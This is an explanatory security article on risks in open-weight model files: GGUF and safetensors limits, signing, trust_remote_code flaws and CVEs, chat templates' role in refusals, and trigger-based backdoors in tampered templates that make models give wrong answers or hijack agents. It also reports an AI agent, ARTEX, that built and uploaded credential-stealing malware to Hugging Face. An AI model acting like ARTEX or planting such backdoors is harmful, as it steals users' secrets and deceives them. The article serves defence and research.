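Since the audit, safetensors has required every byte after the header to belong to a tensor. GGUF's specification has no such rule for the end of the file. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that llama.cpp, LM Studio and similar runtimes read the byte ranges given in the file's tensor list and ignore any data after them without warning.

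The ignored bytes don't run by themselves, and they don't change how the model behaves. An attacker can hide a program in them, but needs some other way to get the user to extract and start it. Düzgün found a malware campaign on Hugging Face that did this.

A runtime could close this gap with the arithmetic safetensors uses, comparing the end of the last tensor with the file's length and allowing for padding. This check might reject some harmless files whose makers had added data at the end, and nobody seems to have counted them.

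Even the stricter rule only establishes that the header accounts for every byte. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the low-order bits of a model's weights, where small changes hardly affect the results. Those bytes belong to a tensor, so a file altered this way would pass all the safetensors loader's checks.

### From a safe format to a safe model

A model in a safe format is safe only if loading the file runs no code, the weights behave as the publisher claims, the other files are harmless, and the publisher is who the user thinks it is.

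PyTorch's *Safetensors* states without qualification, "Loading a Safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code on your machine." There is good reason to believe this, because the format has no instruction that calls a function, but it still depends on the loader having no serious bugs. PyTorch's restricted pickle loader was also meant to block unapproved code, and a flaw let files run commands. A similar flaw is less likely in the safetensors loader, which has much less to do and is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

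A greater risk comes from the software that calls the loader. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in January 2026 that three Python libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and a group including Apple ran code from a model's metadata. The third library, FlexTok, could read its configuration from the `__metadata__` block of a safetensors file. The safetensors loader worked as intended and returned text, which FlexTok then decoded and passed to Hydra, a configuration tool. Hydra takes the name of a function or class along with some arguments and calls it, which is essentially what pickle does with GLOBAL and REDUCE.

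The developers of all three libraries fixed the problem by limiting what the metadata can name, and Unit 42 had found no attacks as of December 2025. It also found that models on Hugging Face relied on more than a hundred Python libraries, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Using Hydra doesn't in itself make a library vulnerable, but with so many libraries using it, the problem could come back. Researchers still want to save complicated objects, and they'll store them elsewhere if the weights format won't hold them.

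A format check doesn't detect changes to the values of the weights. If someone changed the 4 in the example matrix to 40, the file would still have the right length and the loader would accept it. The loader would also accept a large model with a backdoor, because its weights would still be ordinary numbers in tensors of the expected shape. HiddenLayer raised this possibility in its study of the conversion service, where an attacker could have returned an altered model as a valid safetensors file. It added that people can't spot such a change by reading the file, as they might with source code.

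Other files in the repository can also undo the protection. Some repositories include Python files that a runtime may import. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw that let one field in `config.json`, a plain JSON file, run code on a user's machine even if the user had set `trust_remote_code` to false. The flaw affected Transformers for about six months, until version 5.3.0 in March 2026, on machines with the optional `kernels` package.

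Neither format establishes who made a file. GGUF has metadata entries for the author, the organisation and the person who quantized the model, but these are plain text fields that anyone can fill with anything. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository Open OSS Privacy Filter* describes a repository that impersonated a legitimate project. It copied the project's documentation almost word for word, except that it told users to run a script that fetched and ran an attacker's commands.

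Calling a weights format "safe" means that opening the file with a correct loader doesn't run the publisher's code. That protection is a real improvement on pickle, but it is much narrower than what "safe" ordinarily means.

### Model signing

A cryptographic signature can help show where a model came from. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) write in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that hubs give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to produce. Their project is part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

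*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a publisher can sign a model. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the release, a short code that in practice changes if even one byte of the file does. It signs a list of the hashes with a private key that only the publisher holds, and stores the result in a separate signature file, leaving the model unchanged. A user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

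One signature can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template, so verification would fail if somebody replaced only the template. The safetensors loader, by contrast, checks a single file and would accept any well-formed replacement.

Publishers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, a public signing service. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the service issues a certificate that is tied to a developer or training system and valid only long enough to sign one model. It records the certificate and signature in a log, which companies can monitor for models signed in their name without permission.

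A valid signature doesn't show that the files are harmless. OMS works with any format, so a publisher can sign a malicious pickle file or a model that acquired a backdoor during training. The user also has to know which signer to expect. An impostor can produce a valid signature under their own identity, so the Sigstore verification command requires the signer's identity as well as the model.

Converting a model to GGUF or quantizing it changes the file's bytes, so the original developer's signature no longer matches. The repackager can sign the new file, but that signature only shows who repackaged it. Users must still trust the repackager to have started from the right weights and made no other changes.

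Some publishers sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Maruseac and colleagues called version 1.0 of the signing software its first stable release, but Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still the newest version in May 2026, is labeled "Alpha". None of the fourteen files in Qwen3.5-4B's repository is a signature.

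## Custom code shipped beside the weights

The repository for Qwen3.5-4B contains no Python files because runtimes already have the code for its architecture, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came with its own code. A configuration file can set the sizes and options of layers that a library already supports, but it can't describe a new kind of layer. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new positional encoding, the method used to represent the order of a model's tokens. Its inventors have to publish the code with the weights, or every user would have to write it themselves.

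### From configuration file to running code

In Transformers, a field called `auto_map` in `config.json` connects a model to its code. An entry for DeepSeek-R1 looks like this:

```
"auto_map": {"AutoConfig": "configuration_deepseek.DeepseekV3Config"}
```

`AutoConfig` is the Transformers library's general name for the class that holds a model's settings. Its entry consists of the name of a Python file in the repository, a dot, and the name of a class in that file. Transformers downloads the file, imports it and uses the class. Other entries can point to code for the network itself.

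DeepSeek's class only adds to the library's standard settings. But importing the file also runs any top-level code in it, which can read anything the user can, including passwords, and send it elsewhere. This can happen before the library reads any weights, so storing them in safetensors instead of pickle doesn't prevent it.

By default, Transformers does not import such files. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` allows it to import all the code that loading the model calls on, without limiting what that code can do. vLLM and the Chinese hub ModelScope use the same name for their settings. PyTorch Hub, a small collection run by the PyTorch project, has a similar setting called `trust_repo`.

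### How common custom code is

Siddiq and colleagues searched five platforms for repositories that had a custom-code tag or contained Python files with names the loading libraries look for. They reported a total of around 45,000, though the counts in their results add up to 46,097.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Main protection, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | Automated scans and warnings on the site |
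| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | Community guidelines |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | A warning after download |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | A prompt asking whether to trust the repository |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review every contribution |

None of the five has a comprehensive sandbox for custom code, meaning an isolated environment where it could do little harm.

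Only a small share of repositories contain custom code, but these figures don't show how often people download it. The total probably also includes duplicates, because OpenCSG grew suddenly after introducing a tool in 2024 for copying repositories from other sites. On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. The researchers attribute that peak to the release of two large model families, Llama 4 and Qwen3, that month. Their evidence is mainly the timing, and one part of their explanation, a wave of GGUF conversions, is doubtful because those don't need Python code.

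### What the user agrees to

Users who turn on `trust_remote_code` learn what they are consenting to from an error message. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the message from Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It names the file containing the custom code, "which must be executed to correctly load the model", links to the repository and explains how to allow the code to run. It doesn't mention that the code could read the user's passwords. As with PyTorch's restricted loader, the message appears when the user is trying to load the model and includes a quick way to load it.

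Some users never see the message because they copy sample code that already turns the setting on. Siddiq and colleagues found that the code snippets on Hugging Face's model cards contain no warning about the setting.

The same team read 612 developer discussions about these settings, mostly from GitHub. Many developers thought that `trust_remote_code` only let the library load metadata. Others confused it with choosing a version of the model. In many posts, developers treated the setting as a technical obstacle. A model wouldn't load, or a tool didn't pass the setting on, and they wanted to know where to put it. Other developers understood the risk and refused to turn the setting on, and some of them edited the library or the model's files to avoid it. The sample can't show how common each attitude is, because people mostly post when something has gone wrong, and the researchers kept GitHub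 issues only if the setting's name was in the title.

Custom code is easier to inspect than a pickle file because it is plain Python text. The repositories in the study averaged fewer than three Python files each, so someone who knows Python could feasibly read them, but this is much less practical for a company that tries dozens of models a week.

The user's consent is weakest when the code changes, because the user approves a repository and Transformers fetches its latest version by default. If the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's account, uploads new code, Transformers will run it the next time the user loads the model. It prints a warning that lists the new files, with the advice "Make sure to double-check they do not contain any added malicious code," but runs the code without waiting for an answer. On an automated server, there may be nobody to read the warning.

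Users can pin a revision, which tells the library to use one exact version. Without a pin, a single load can mix files from different versions. Zaban and Shani found that Transformers settles on a version when it reads the configuration, but in some cases looks up the latest version again when it fetches the code. Code uploaded between those two steps then runs under the consent the user gave for the earlier files. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

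### Weaknesses in honest code

A well-meaning publisher can still write careless code. Siddiq and colleagues used static analysers, programs that search code for risky patterns without running it, to look for weaknesses. Many repositories contain old scripts that play no part in loading, so the team first mapped which functions call which, starting from the files that the libraries import. This narrowed the search from 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run while a model loads.

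The code analyser Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, CodeQL flagged 5.2% and Semgrep 4.6%. Most of the alerts were trivial. About 78% of Bandit's alerts were for `assert` statements, which stop a program when something isn't as expected. Another 10,097 were for passwords written into the code, but many of these are probably false, because Bandit treats "token" in a variable's name as a sign of a password and tokenizer code is full of names like `pad_token`. More than 98% of CodeQL's alerts were for comparisons whose timing might reveal a secret, which rarely matters in code that builds a neural network.

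Semgrep's results are more worrying. About two thirds of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face (1,737) involved unsafe loading of saved objects, mainly with pickle, and another 517 involved running text as code. Users who trust the author of such code may also be trusting whoever made the files it opens. Bandit found 3,803 places where custom code downloads something from Hugging Face without fixing the version. A user who has pinned the main repository could still get different files from these downloads later.

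The smaller platforms vary widely. Bandit flagged 12 of PyTorch Hub's 26 repositories. The most common weakness was running text as an operating system command, which is dangerous if an outsider can influence the text.

The researchers also searched for malware, using 7,657 signatures of known malicious or suspicious content. About 7% of the Hugging Face repositories matched, but more than four fifths of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format, and they saw no clear evidence of embedded malware. They then tried four scanners of the kind Hugging Face uses and got no alerts about code that runs during loading. This is only mildly reassuring, because those scanners mainly inspect saved model files and hardly look at Python source.

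### Flaws in the safeguard

Users who leave `trust_remote_code` off rely on the library to block a model's custom code. In 2026, researchers disclosed five vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's libraries that let code run anyway.

| Vulnerability | Library | Cause | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | A configuration file could make the library fetch and import code by a route with no consent check | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with the `kernels` package; fixed in 5.3.0 |
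| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | For one type of model, a value in the downloaded configuration replaced the user's refusal | 5.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | The check missed some code in local copies and in second repositories | All before 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | The check and the loader had different rules for recognising custom code | Fixed in 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | The repository could change between the check and the download | Fixed in 0.38.0 |

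The first vulnerability, the one from Pluto Security mentioned earlier, involves kernels, which are small programs that speed up particular calculations. Transformers could download them from Hugging Face as Python packages. The developers had built a consent check for custom model code but hadn't applied it to kernels. Version 5.3.0 requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside an official Hugging Face collection, and it stops configuration files from setting the two internal fields involved. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security traced the vulnerable route to a change in 4.56.0, so its narrower range is probably correct.

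The second flaw is the clearest case of ignoring a user's refusal to run custom code. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a user could explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to false, and Transformers would still use the value from the publisher's file when it loaded a nested part of the model. The flaw affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between images.

All three Diffusers vulnerabilities arose because the library checked for consent to run custom code in the wrong place. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) explains that the check was in the function that downloads a model, while a later step loaded the code. Loading a copy from a local disk therefore skipped the check along with the download. Version 0.38.0 moves the check into a function that all custom code must pass through before it is loaded. This is a better design because it doesn't depend on the developers having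 thought of every way to load the code.

Neither Pluto Security nor Zaban and Shani report any attacks that used these flaws. Hugging Face responded fairly quickly, fixing the kernel flaw ten days after Pluto Security reported it and releasing the corrected Diffusers about six weeks after hearing from Zaban and Shani. But Transformers users had little reason to update quickly. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a line about routine kernel fixes, and the public vulnerability record appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

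Pluto Security counts 232 million downloads of affected versions in the six months before the fix. That figure overstates the danger, because the `kernels` package was downloaded only about 1.7 million times in the same period.

### Credential theft by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog described an attack that relied on the normal use of custom code, not on a flaw in the library. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. A new Hugging Face account published what looked like a small Llama model. The repository's configuration pointed to Python files that collected passwords and access keys from the host machine and sent them to the attacker. Two pickle files contained the same payload.

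The program first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the machine used to upload it, so the stolen data included the attacker's own keys and a task list. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model, but couldn't identify the person directing it. Five hours after the upload, the account returned under another name with a second model. It had no weights, so there was nothing for a pickle scanner to check, and Hugging Face's site showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

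The custom code could run only for users who had turned on `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked the pickle files. The lack of a warning from the scans is less encouraging, because they are the main protection for people who have turned the setting on. The case also suggests that such attacks are becoming easy to make, even if this one was clumsy.

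### Whether new architectures need this mechanism

The main argument for allowing custom code is that new architectures couldn't spread without it. Siddiq and colleagues largely accept this, and they are right that somebody has to supply the code. Waiting for a library's maintainers to add each new design would slow research and favour well-known laboratories, whose models the maintainers are likely to add first.

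Still, the need for custom code is often temporary, because users no longer need the publisher's copy once a library includes the architecture. Developers in the discussions repeatedly asked maintainers to bring custom code into their libraries. Reviewing every repository by hand, as OpenMMLab does for its 16, would be unworkable on a site that gained 4,898 repositories with custom code in one month. But many of those are probably variants of a few popular models, and a reviewer who had approved one model's code could approve identical copies automatically.

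Hugging Face has already removed a similar mechanism for datasets. *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, from trackr.live, recounts that a dataset could once include a Python script that ran when someone loaded it, until version 4.0.0 of the Datasets library ended this in July 2025. This precedent is only partly helpful for models, because a publisher can usually convert data to a standard format, whereas a new architecture is a new calculation that has to exist as code somewhere.

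Users can limit what that code can access. Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated container with no credentials and no outgoing network connection. The program JFrog found would have had little to steal there and no way to send it. But each operator has to set this up, and most people trying out a model on a laptop won't.

A less disruptive improvement would be for Transformers to record which version of the code the user approved and stop when the code changes. It currently prints a warning and continues. Updates from honest publishers would no longer reach users automatically, but new architectures could still spread as they do now.

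## Chat templates, and what a model's refusals owe to them

Most chat models also come with a much smaller program, the chat template. Runtimes execute it every time someone sends a message, without a consent prompt. The text it produces affects how the model behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests.

A model reads a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, so its developer has to choose a format for the messages. The model learns to hold conversations from many examples in that format, and anyone who runs it later should use the same one, down to the line breaks. According to Fogel and colleagues, the wrong format makes a model perform worse and can stop it from producing a proper answer.

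### One conversation in two formats

Suppose an operator gives a model the system message (a standing instruction) "Answer briefly." A user asks for the capital of Peru, and the model answers "Lima." The table shows what surrounds these three messages in ChatML, which Alibaba's Qwen models use, and in the format of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

| Position in the text | ChatML | Llama 2 |
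|---|---|---|
| Before the system message | A start marker, the word `system`, a line break | A token for the start of the text, a marker that opens an instruction, a marker that opens the system message |
| After the system message | An end marker, a line break | A marker that closes the system message |
| Before the question | A start marker, the word `user`, a line break | Line breaks only |
| After the question | An end marker, a line break | A marker that closes the instruction |
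| Before the answer | A start marker, the word `assistant`, a line break | Nothing but a space |
| After the answer | An end marker | A token for the end of the text |

ChatML formats every message the same way, so a developer can add a role by using a new word as its label. Llama 2's format puts the system message inside the user's instruction and has no label for the assistant. The model has to learn to answer after the marker that closes the instruction, whereas in ChatML the label `assistant` and a line break come just before the answer.

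### How formats came to travel with models

The developers of early open-weight chat models each chose a prompt format, and users copied it by hand from sample code or documentation. Alpaca, a Stanford model from 2023, marked the parts of a prompt with plain-text headings. People also used formats with the wrong models. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier research that trained and tested Llama 2's chat model in Alpaca's format, although Llama 2 had its own.

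*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatML as its example of a chat template. OpenAI published ChatML in 2023 and had designed it for models that people couldn't download, but it spread to Qwen and many other open-weight models. Later in 2023, Hugging Face let its Transformers library store a Jinja template in the tokenizer's settings, so a runtime could apply a model's format without the operator knowing what it was. This made formats easier to use but not uniform. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in the GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, although many of these are probably variants of a few common ones.

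Because a template is a program, developers can give it other jobs, such as adding a default system message. If the operator hasn't supplied one, the template for Qwen2.5 inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) includes a prompt that begins with the same words. The template probably added them, since the prompt's other instructions are all in the user's message.

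Templates also handle tools that the model can request, such as web search. They insert descriptions of the tools into the text and mark the results that come back. Qwen3's template has a switch for the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. If the operator turns reasoning off, the template inserts an empty reasoning block, and the model goes straight to the answer. The template also leaves out the reasoning behind answers to earlier questions, which saves space but means the model can't reread it. An application's record of a conversation can therefore differ quite a lot from what the model read.

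### Wrong templates and refusals

A template can be wrong by accident. A repackager may copy one from a related model, or a programmer may write the format by hand and forget a marker. The model usually still answers, so the mistake can go unnoticed. Someone can also alter a template on purpose to change what a model does, but that problem has different remedies.

A wrong template can weaken refusals because safety training uses many examples in which a harmful request arrives in the model's own chat format and the right answer is to refuse. A model could learn from these to refuse harmful requests in general, or only when they come in that format. Both habits would score equally well in training, so the difference would show only when someone runs the model in another format.

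Jiang and colleagues tested this with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. They sent the requests in each model's own format, in ChatML, and without any markers. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers, and the table gives the share it labelled harmful.

| Model | Own format | No markers | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% |
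| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% |

Removing the markers made all four models less safe, but using another model family's markers often didn't. Llama 3 refused about as reliably in ChatML as in its own format, and Mistral's model gave fewer harmful answers in ChatML. This is probably because those markers still make the text look like a conversation with an assistant, whereas bare text looks more like something to continue. So the danger comes more from losing the signs of a conversation than from the mismatch, though Vicuna is an exception.

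Lyu and colleagues found a smaller effect for Llama 2. On DirectHarm4, their own set of 400 harmful requests, 2.75% of the model's answers were harmful in the chat format, compared with 11.75% and 16.25% in two plain-text formats. On AdvBench, the share was 0.19% in both kinds of format. Their plain-text formats still indicated that the model was answering an instruction, and they counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest of five scores. These choices may explain why the 0.19% is so much lower than the 12.7% that Jiang and colleagues found.

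Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same weakness. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested three small models from the second half of 2024 on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Without the chat format, the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 35% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 18% to 34% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 12% to 18% for Gemma 2 2B. They also removed parts of the template one at a time, and no single part explained the results. For Qwen, removing only the role labels led to more harmful answers than removing everything (49% against 32%).

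In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model from 2025, answered safely less often without its chat template. Its rate of safe answers fell from 93% to 65% on one test set, and by 5 and 9 percentage points on two others.

*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) reports the most extreme result. Google's Gemma 4 E2B refused 65 of 75 biology prompts in its proper format and none without it. Some of those prompts were harmless, so many of the 65 refusals may have been mistakes. The result is therefore better evidence of how strongly the format controls refusals than of how safe the model is. All these 2026 tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so it is less clear how much the format matters for the largest open-weight models.

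### Evidence that safety training causes the gap

Liu and colleagues also measured the gap before and after safety training, using two small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 and that initially refused fairly little. Before safety training, removing the template hardly changed the average share of safe answers, which fell by 1.2 points for the 7B model and rose by 1.3 points for the 14B model. After ordinary supervised safety training, in which a model imitates good answers, removing the template lowered the share by 12.8 points for the 7B model and 7.6 points for the 14B model.

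This is good evidence that safety training ties refusals to the format, but most of the benefit remained without the template. On one test set, training raised the 7B model's share of safe answers from 35% to 99% with the template and to 78% without it. The original models also rarely refused, so they could hardly have shown a large gap on that set.

Developers can train against the problem. Liu and colleagues show the model each example again with the template hidden and train it to give the same safe answer. Combined with harmless examples that contain alarming words, this cut the 7B model's gap from 12.8 to 3.6 points. For Qwen3-4B, the gap fell only from 15.8 to 12.9 points with supervised training, but from 13.5 to 5.4 with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it generates itself.

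Jiang and colleagues had earlier trained Vicuna on examples with altered formats. After twenty passes through the data, the model gave no harmful answers in their tests when prompts had no markers or used ChatML. Its score on a test of conversation quality fell from 6.28 to 6.02, which might make a developer hesitate to use the method.

### The tokens just before the answer

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for where in the text a model decides whether to refuse. They focused on the tokens between the request and the answer; Llama 3's format has five. These tokens are the same for every request, but the model's internal state at each one varies because it depends on all the preceding text. The model computes the first word of its answer from its state at the last of these tokens.

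The researchers gave six models pairs of harmful and harmless requests of equal length. They first looked at the models' attention heads, the components that each separately let one position in the text draw on earlier ones. When the request was harmful, some heads shifted their attention from the request to the template's closing tokens. One head in Llama 3 8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request, but on the template's word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

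Attention alone doesn't show what causes a refusal, so the team also ran a swapping experiment. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced its internal values at certain positions with those from a harmless request and measured how far it moved towards complying. Changing a few important heads at the closing tokens had a large effect, but changing the same heads at the request itself had little. When a model starts its answer, it seems to rely mainly on a summary of the request gathered at the closing tokens.

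This suggests that removing the template does so much damage because the model then lacks the positions where it normally gathers that summary. But those positions can't be completely fixed, or Llama 3 would not have refused so well in ChatML.

Leong and colleagues tried to make refusals less dependent on these positions by checking the model's internal state throughout its answer. When the state looked harmful, they strengthened the signal that leads to refusal. One known method of bypassing refusals succeeded 94.3% of the time against Gemma 2 9B without this change and 11.9% with it. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 56.6% to 16.2%.

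### Templates in further training

People who fine-tune a chat model for a task usually train it with the same template they will use afterwards. Lyu and colleagues found that this can weaken refusals even if the new data is harmless. They trained Llama 2 7B on school maths problems in its basic chat format, and the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm4 rose from 2.75% to 11%. When both training and testing included Meta's recommended safety prompt, a system message asking for safe answers, the share rose from 0% to 18%.

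The best combination was training without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards. Only 1.1% of answers were then harmful, and the model solved 30.0% of the maths problems, compared with 33.5% when the safety prompt was present throughout. The model had apparently learned to answer without refusing mainly in the format of its new training data, so a different format restored more of its earlier behaviour.

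Budathoki and colleagues saw something similar in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They distilled models on harmless instructions and tested them in the normal chat format. On the SORRY-Bench test set, Gemma 2 2B's share of harmful answers rose from 16% to 51% after distillation in the chat format, but only to 19% after distillation in plain text. They suggest training in plain text and deploying with the chat template, though this makes the model somewhat worse at following instructions.

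A further drawback of plain-text training is that it protects the model in normal use partly by moving the damage to another format. In their own tests without the chat format, the Gemma model distilled in plain text gave harmful answers 41% of the time, up from 20% before distillation. Qwen's share rose from 45% to 58%, slightly more than after distillation in the chat format.

A model that refuses less after fine-tuning may no longer detect harmful requests, or it may still detect them and comply anyway. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. All the training data was harmless, but 84 versions became at least 10 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests.

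For each original model, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple formula that separates harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal state, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, however, harmful and harmless requests were typically only 38% as far apart as in the original model in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the other versions.

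One of their examples is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. They scored it on a scale where 0 was typical of harmless requests and 1 of harmful ones. At the template's last token, the request scored 1.02 in the original Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Alpaca's general instructions, the score fell to 0.52 and the model started writing a plan for the robbery. After training on maths problems instead, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

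Fine-tuning also made an unrelated probe, for request length, less accurate at the template's last token, so some change there is normal. But the harmfulness score tracked the loss of refusals much more closely. The probe can't prove that the model uses this information to decide whether to refuse. Still, the result fits the swapping experiments by Leong and colleagues and suggests that a repair should focus on how the model turns recognition of harm into refusal.

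### Protective instructions in the template

A template can also make a model safer. Before any fine-tuning, Meta's safety prompt reduced Llama 2's harmful answers on DirectHarm4 from 2.75% to zero. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), an instruction to act as a safety monitor raised refusals on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. A developer can put such an instruction in the template as the default system message, so that operators get it even if they never think about safety. Fogel and colleagues add that protective logic in the template is harder for users to get around than an ordinary system prompt, because it is out of their reach.

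The instruction can worsen a model's performance. Lyu and colleagues report that Meta's prompt lowered the untuned Llama 2's score on the maths problems from 20.3% to 6.5%. Operators who see results like that have a legitimate reason to remove it. They may also remove it without noticing, since writing their own system message replaces a default like Qwen2.5's.

Whoever runs an open-weight model can change its template in a text editor or tell the runtime to use a different one. Protective instructions in the template can therefore restrain a service's users only as long as its operator leaves them in place.

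## Tampered chat templates

A repackager can edit a chat template as easily as an operator can, and then publish it in a GGUF file under a well-known model's name without changing the developer's weights. Fogel and colleagues showed that an edited template can carry a backdoor, and in November 2026 a researcher reported that attackers on Hugging Face were using such templates.

### Between the user and the model

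Each time a user sends a message, the chat template runs before the model processes it. Chat windows normally don't show the template's output, so users are unlikely to see any sentence it adds to the model's input.

Security software usually misses the addition too. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), an early description of the problem for the company Pillar Security, explains that such software monitors the messages between an application and the runtime. The runtime applies the template later, after it receives the messages.

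A template can also add text to the system message, which models learn to treat as instructions from the operator. An attacker who hides text in a web page has to get the model to mistake it for an instruction, which is unnecessary for text in the system message.

The attacker needs only an account on a hub, not access to the model's training or the victim's computer. Fogel and colleagues built a backdoor that adds fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. Unusual logic may not look suspicious, because models that use tools or process images often need complicated templates.

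### Attacks on the computer and attacks on the model

A malicious template can break out of the Jinja interpreter and attack the computer. In 2024 the researcher Patrick Peng found this flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), the package took the template from the GGUF file and ran it without a sandbox, so a specially written template could run an attacker's commands. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 in OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024).

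The maintainers fixed it in version 0.2.72 by restricting what templates can do. Runtimes written in C++ are less exposed to this kind of attack because, as Düzgün notes, their template engines don't run on Python.

A template can also attack the model by adding instructions to the text the model reads. This attack needs only the ordinary ability to read messages and add text, which Qwen2.5's template uses to insert its default system message. A sandbox limits the functions a template can call but doesn't remove this ability, so a runtime with the 2024 fix is still open to this attack.

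### Testing a template backdoor

Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase chosen by the attacker. If the phrase is there, the template adds a hidden instruction; otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template.

The test covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and 500 with the tampered one, first without the trigger and then with it in every question. The hidden instruction was to give wrong but believable answers.

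On average, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly with the original template and no trigger, but only 14.8% with the tampered template and the trigger. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, but the correct answer was a priest.

Without the trigger, the tampered template caused no measurable loss of accuracy, because the model received the same text as it would from the original template. Testing a downloaded model therefore can't reveal the backdoor unless a test question happens to contain the trigger.

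Larger models mostly followed the hidden instruction more reliably. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 71.8% to 19.2% for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen3-4B remained the most accurate, at 67.6%. In another test, the instruction was to include a certain link. No model did so without the trigger. With it, an average of 90% of answers contained the link when the instruction was to put it in visible text, and 81% when the instruction was to put it in a comment that readers wouldn't normally see.

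The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models in four runtimes (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang) and got similar results. This is unsurprising because all four run the template before the model processes any input.

These experiments show what happens once a trigger appears, but the researchers added the triggers themselves. The number of real users a backdoor would affect depends on how often they type the trigger phrase, and an attacker can choose a very common one.

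### Agents

An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as an email account or a web browser, so a hidden instruction can make it take harmful actions as well as write false statements. Fogel and colleagues report 3,868 episodes (attempts at a task) on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted with the tampered template.

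| Model | AgentDojo, no trigger | AgentDojo, trigger | ASB, no trigger | ASB, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | At most 0.8% | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | At most 0.8% | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | At most 0.8% | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

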